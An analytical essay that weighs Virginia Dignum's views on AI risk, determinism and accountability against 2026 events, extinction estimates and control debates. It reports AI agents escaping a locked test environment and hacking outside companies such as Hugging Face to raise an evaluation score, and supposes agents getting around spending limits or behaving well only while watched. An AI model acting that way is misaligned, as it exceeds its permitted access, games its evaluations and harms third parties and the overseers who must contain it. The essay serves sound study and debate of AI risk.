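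The second result is a harder test for her list of human abilities. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Complex reasoning and the ability to relate concepts therefore no longer belong on a list of things AI struggles with, at least in mathematics.

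The proof also partly supports Dignum, because a person and a machine found it together and a community of people certified it. But Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The partnership became less equal as the work went on, and it may not be necessary for the next problem.

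Neither result tests empathy or moral judgement, and neither affects Dignum's claim that only people can answer for what a system does. In the January essay she writes that climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy are "not problems of insufficient intelligence" but of governance and collective will, and a proof about prime numbers is no evidence against that. The results do weaken her case where she relies on AI remaining incapable. She would lose little by dropping that part, because if machines can do more of the work, it matters more who owns them and who decides what they are for.

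### AI and the weather

Dignum also argues against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society can only adapt. She wrote *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had spoken at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari argued that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can learn and make decisions independently. Dignum admits that her first reaction to him missed the points it should have made. On reflection, she argues that treating AI as a force in history hides the institutions that design, finance and regulate it, and she calls technological determinism "abdication" rather than analysis.

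In the Carnegie Council interview, she compared the mistaken view to how people think about the weather. They can read the forecast and take an umbrella, but they cannot stop the rain. Policymakers who think of AI this way try only to deal with its consequences. But people build AI, she said, so they also have "the option of not building it".

She thinks the belief persists because it is useful to people who are raising money. In *Is AI the new Tulip Mania?* (2026), she describes how Dutch speculators in the 1630s took rising prices as proof that tulip bulbs were important, and so bought more. She told the Carnegie Council about a film clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that once OpenAI has built a powerful enough AI, it will ask the AI how to earn a return for investors. She also recalled former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt saying that the climate problem was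 too big for people and that the only thing to do was to invest massively in AI. Both men use what they hope AI will do to justify spending money on it now.

When companies profit from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the claim false. Dignum goes further and says that the investment can never pay for itself, but she gives no figures in the interview. Kirkus Reviews faults her book *The AI Paradox* for giving less attention to government funding and to the "AI winters", when investment dried up after researchers had promised too much. The AI winters would have given her a better argument. They are some of the best historical evidence for her view because they show that the pace of AI research has depended on decisions about money.

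In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI. In her response, *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Dignum welcomes the encyclical's attention to the power of private companies but criticises it for skipping "question zero", her term for whether anyone should develop certain AI systems at all and, if so, who, how fast, and with what democratic mandate. She would have liked the Pope to say that "no" is a legitimate answer and that moratoriums and prohibitions in specific domains are compatible with progress.

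This is in some tension with her 2023 position, when she and her colleagues opposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One can reconcile the two by stressing the words "specific domains", since a government could, for instance, ban AI from deciding who gets welfare payments while leaving companies free to train any model they like. But if the pace of development is a proper subject for democratic choice, a general pause is one option, and she needs a reason to reject it other than that it slows research.

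People who want to halt the development of superintelligence accept most of this argument. MIRI's researchers, for example, would not campaign for a halt if they thought a halt was impossible. Dignum writes that speculation about superintelligence can legitimise rapid deployment, because companies say they must "race forward". That fairly describes some executives, but the same speculation has led others to call for an end to the race.

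### Choices that nobody can make alone

The strongest argument for inevitability starts from competition, not from the idea that technology is a force of nature. In a simple example, two companies must each decide whether to pause work on a more powerful model, and the outcomes are scored in points. If both pause, each gets three points. If both continue, each gets two, because they spend heavily and take risks for no lasting lead. If only one continues, it gets four and the other gets one. Each company gains a point by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had paused.

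Dignum is right that people are making choices throughout this example, but neither company can reach the better outcome on its own. A government could change the result by imposing a two-point penalty on any company that continues, since each would then do better to pause. The problem is harder between states because no higher authority can impose the penalty, and each state would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

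The numbers also depend on how dangerous the companies think the technology is. Suppose they believe that if either continues, a disaster will lose them ten points each. A company that pauses then ends up one point worse off than if it had continued when its rival continues, but nine points better off when its rival also pauses. Pausing is therefore the better choice unless the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to continue. People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to accept that competition forces them to continue, unless they believe they would build the technology more safely than their rivals. Dignum doubts that superintelligence is the most urgent threat, so she still faces the first version of the problem, in which companies do gain by racing.

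Dignum acknowledges this. She writes in her essay on Harari, "Superintelligence is not our central challenge. Coordination is." Her essay on the encyclical observes that governments depend economically on AI companies and fear being left behind. Her remedies are less convincing. Brian Clegg recommends *The AI Paradox* in his review but finds it far stronger on the issues than on solutions, which tend to rely on "international bodies that seem incapable of much action". Dignum herself wrote in May that the United Nations was too fragile to exercise effective authority over the companies.

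One precedent for restraint dates from 1974, when leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The field largely held back until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. But few laboratories could do the work then, and it had little commercial value yet. AI companies have far more at stake, and their governments regard them as strategic assets. Even so, Dignum noted in an essay on pacing AI that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to slow down.

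## Extinction warnings, AI agents and loss of control, July to December 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

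Three days later Dignum replied with an essay called *Pacing is not direction*. The title fits the complaint she made in May about the Pope's encyclical, since people can agree on how fast to build a system without asking whether to build it at all. Some signatories cared about more than speed. Edward Hughes wrote that AI will benefit society only if people understand how large numbers of users rely on it together, and that this understanding takes time. His comment is close to Dignum's view of AI as a socio-technical system.

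The warnings became more alarming in September. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Amodei followed with an essay on slowing down. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

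AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and executives had already asked the world in 2023 to take the risk of extinction as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. But this time journalists from at least five countries asked Dignum about AI "taking control". She compiled her answers on 12 September in *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026).

### What a percentage needs

Dignum writes that nobody can properly put a number on the chance of AI-caused extinction. A forecaster would need a set of comparable cases (a "reference class"), a model of how the event comes about, and data for checking the estimate, and she finds none of these for extinction. An insurer pricing fire cover for a house has all three. The reference class might be wooden houses of the same age. The insurer also knows how fires start and spread, and therefore which features of a house affect the risk,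 such as the wiring. If 300 of 100,000 such houses burnt down last year, 0.3 per cent is a sensible estimate of the annual risk, and the insurer can check it against next year's fires.

Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to record it. A forecaster could instead break the event into steps. For example, companies build a capable enough system, its goals turn out badly, it gets around oversight, it gains enough power to do great harm, and people fail to recover. If each step is 90 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the overall probability is 59 per cent. At 80 per cent per step it is 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 3 per cent. Listing the steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but there are no data for choosing between 90 and 50. This helps explain why published estimates are spread across the whole scale, as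 Dignum complains.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related objection. He defines risk as the product of hazard (the probability of a harmful event), exposure (the value of what it threatens) and vulnerability (how badly the event would damage it). He thinks "AI" is far too vague to count as a hazard. The exposure is every human life until the Sun burns out, so even a tiny invented probability makes the risk enormous and almost any precaution look worthwhile.

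Governments cannot always wait for good data before deciding what to do. For example, a compulsory safety test might cost €50 million and halve the chance of an AI accident that would cause €20 billion of damage. The test would pay for itself if the accident were more than 0.5 per cent likely without it. An official who puts the probability at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent can both support the test. A government that refuses it because nobody can calculate the probability is acting as if the figure were below 0.5 per cent. Rough judgements are therefore unavoidable, but people should present them as judgements, which is much of what Dignum asks of journalists.

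She also notes that the numbers usually come from people with a professional or commercial stake in the answer. Hubinger works for an AI company, and Benthall observes that AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Coxon is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he gave up his job. Amodei has an obvious interest, but his warning about the internet includes a date, so by September 2027 outsiders should be able to test whether AI agents have the abilities he described.

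Dignum's title, "No, AI will not kill us all", goes further than her argument. It predicts that AI will not cause extinction, but if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can show that it is close to zero. She also writes that there is "no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI". Even if that were true, it would leave the question open, because an unprecedented event may give little evidence in advance.

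One could read the title as a claim that the blame for killing always falls on people and never on AI. Its second half supports this reading: "But handing companies control without accountability might." Taken literally, this means that careless use of AI might kill everyone. She probably did not mean it so literally, but if she did, she and Hubinger disagree more about the cause than about the danger.

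### Carelessness and capability

Dignum goes through the usual disaster scenarios and attributes each to "the lack of accountability and the carelessness of those deploying it" rather than to the capability of the system. She argues that an AI system can contribute to a nuclear exchange only if a state has connected automated systems to its warning or launch chain and removed the human decision. She calls this a policy choice and says arms control bodies are negotiating over it now.

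A false alarm in 1983 shows both the value of the human decision and a gap in her argument. On 26 September that year, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong. A human still made the decision, and that may have prevented a war. But the automated system had still brought war closer, and another officer might have believed it. An AI system with a much better record than those satellites would be harder to doubt when it was wrong.

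Capability matters in ordinary cases too. Suppose an office leaves a program running unsupervised over the weekend with full access to its computers. A program that can only correct spelling would damage a few documents, but one that can find security flaws in other companies' systems may lead to a police investigation. The staff were equally careless in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from what the program could do. A regulator who wants to prevent the second outcome has good reason to watch capabilities as well as the people who deploy the programs.

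Someone can focus on accountability and still take the risk of extinction seriously. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, including extinction, classifies them by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act together and whether they intend harm. It includes harm from unanticipated interactions between many AI systems, which might occur even if each company supervised its own system properly and no one was careless.

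Franzen agrees with Dignum that the greater danger is people using AI against other people. But one of his reasons is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Dignum could not use that argument, because she denies that AI systems have a will or intentions.

### Harm from ordinary software

For Dignum, the best evidence of harm comes from software that public bodies have already used. Her first example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax office used a model that scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The authority found that in May 2018 the tax office still held records of the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted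 in January 2014.

The model flagged applications for officials to check, and much of the damage came afterwards. Officials demanded back entire years of benefits over small paperwork mistakes. They also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Some families lost their homes, and some had children placed in care. The government resigned in January 2021.

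Dignum writes that the families were "wrongly accused of fraud by an automated risk system". The wording is odd for someone who objects to headlines about AI taking control, because officials made the accusations. A fairer model would have prevented only part of the harm, so the case supports her main argument better than her summary of it does.

She adds Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices, and the UK Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on faulty accounting software. In all three cases, people trusted a system and ignored those it harmed. The cases are strong evidence for outside checks and a right of appeal. We can learn less from them about AI agents, because none of these systems could look for another way to reach its goal when someone blocked the first.

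Dignum claims that the "armageddon narrative" pushes such harms off the front page, but the 2024 experiments found little sign that readers stop caring about them. A poll that Franzen cites suggests the same. In September 2026, 64 per cent of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI would probably threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80 per cent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

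### Whether agents escape

Dignum writes that "agents do not escape". She argues that hacking and acquiring resources take computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. She says reports of AI models scheming or resisting shutdown come from constructed tests that prompt the behaviour, and that these reports show "a pattern in text, not a decision".

Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a case that is difficult for her position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent's commands may well be patterns in text, but other computers carry them out, so an artificial test affected real companies.

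Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Dignum can explain much of this in her own terms. People at OpenAI trained the agents, gave them computers, set them a test with a score to improve, and built an environment with a gap in it, and someone is responsible for each of those decisions. The people who fear losing control can point out that OpenAI had locked the environment to keep the agents in. Nobody there chose an attack on Hugging Face or meant to grant the access it required. Dignum's claim that people grant all such access therefore holds for the computers but not, in any useful sense, for the open internet.

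The word "escape" does not establish whether an AI agent had intentions or who is responsible for it. Gas can escape from a cracked pipe without any intent, and the owner of the pipe is still liable. A newspaper can report that an agent escaped without suggesting that it wanted freedom, provided the report also names the company that was supposed to contain it.

Other companies reported similar incidents. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its agents at four companies and Meta disclosed one. He compares the reports to cockroaches because anyone who sees one should expect more. The companies may have searched their records harder after July, so the disclosures do not prove that the behaviour was becoming more common, but they do make a single careless team an unlikely explanation. Other explanations include a shared fault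 in how companies train agents, which would worry Hubinger, and shared commercial pressure, which would worry Dignum, and both could be true.

A group of US state lawmakers drew on both in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They called the incidents a "warning shot" and wrote that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue. They also sponsored laws that regulate the companies. Penalties give a company a reason to be careful, but if its engineers cannot predict what a model will do, being careful may mean not running it.

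OpenAI's pause in training can also be read in two ways. The company was able to stop, so people had not lost control in any general sense. But it stopped only after its agents had broken into other companies, and no one can order a stop before noticing the problem. Axios reports that Altman later said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". Unlike Dignum, he was treating capability as part of the problem.

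By December, Amodei was proposing rules that Dignum might support. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they include compulsory risk assessments, outside auditing, independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Dignum's essay has a similar weakness, since she treats disasters as failures of care and says little about what happens if careful people still do not know how to control a system.

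### The paperclip problem

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known illustration of that possibility. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* describes a fuller version, in which the AI keeps improving itself to find new ways of getting paperclips and resists every attempt to divert it. It eventually turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

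Dignum calls this a thought experiment about specification, not a prediction. The designer specified a goal and forgot the limits. She compares the designer to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Stuart Russell uses the same myth to explain the alignment problem, so the two sides largely agree on what can go wrong, but they disagree about how much of it engineers have solved. Dignum says researchers on autonomous agents have understood and addressed this design failure for thirty years by giving software explicit norms.

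A factory might tell its purchasing agent to buy 10,000 paperclips by Friday for no more than €500. If the agent is a traditional one, an engineer writes the spending limit as a rule, and the program checks every plan against it. The agent can only search a catalogue, compare prices and place an order, so the engineer can work out in advance what it might do.

An agent built on a language model receives the same limit in the form of a sentence. It will usually comply, because its training made that likely, but no engineer can point to the part of the model that guarantees it. It can also do almost anything that a person could do by writing. If the paperclips cost €600, it might email a colleague in another department and ask her to pay the other €100, so that the agent itself spends only €500. Nobody wrote a rule against this because the older system could not send such an email.

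Limits outside the model carry over much better. The factory's bank can refuse any payment above €500, whatever the agent intends, and an engineer can test the refusal. Such limits may be the most useful thing today's companies can take from Dignum's field. But the locked environment at OpenAI was also an outside limit. These limits work only while the agent can't find gaps in them, and agents are getting better at finding gaps.

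Dignum's claim that the problem "has been understood, and addressed" is therefore true mainly of older kinds of agent. In 2025 she and Frank Dignum complained that agents built on language models mostly lack explicit norms. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who, like Dignum, is not mainly worried about superintelligence, treats the problem as unsolved. In the interview *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026), he asks how anyone can be confident that a model will not start cheating, lying or "pretending to be less capable than it is".

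*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic analysis, gives a different reason to doubt the paperclip story. It assumes that the strong can take whatever the weak own. To gain more power, a paperclip AI could build a second AI that specialises in acquiring it. But the second AI would be stronger and could take everything, including the paperclips. If people cannot control a more powerful AI, the paperclip AI cannot either, so it would leave the second one switched off. The argument offers limited comfort, because it depends on the control problem being real and fails if the first AI finds a solution that people have missed.

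Dignum considers a legitimate task that runs out of control more realistic than the paperclip story. Her example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply before they recovered most of the loss within minutes. She warns that unsupervised agents running a payment system, a power grid or a supply chain could fail in the same way. During the crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. This simple limit worked well, but the trading programs had no way around it. An agent that tried to get around such a pause to finish its task would be harder to stop.

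### AI as a normal technology

Dignum cites *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, to support her view that AI "is not a different kind of thing". They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, important technologies that changed society over decades because organisations needed time to adapt. They expect people to stay in control through familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and restricted access.

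Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more practical answer to the paperclip problem than Dignum's. They argue that a business would not let an AI system run anything important until it had done well at less important work, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage. This is persuasive for systems that fail openly, but less so for one that behaves well while people are watching, a possibility they regard as an engineering problem. Caution about where to deploy a system also cannot prevent harm that occurs before deployment, as in the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test.

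They are also sceptical of superintelligence as a concept. They would rather ask how much power a system has to change the world around it than how intelligent it is. This brings them close to Dignum, because people grant much of that power. They also do not treat test scores as a good guide to how useful a model is. A model that passes a bar exam has not shown that it can do a lawyer's job, because that job involves different work from answering exam questions. This objection mostly does not apply to scores on real freelance projects, which have also risen quickly.

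Narayanan and Kapoor ask more of governments than Dignum does when she remarks that "we have laws for" the use of AI to surveil and coerce people. They want policy to aim mainly at resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it when prevention fails. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether they fail because of a criminal gang, a bad software update or an AI agent optimizing its score.
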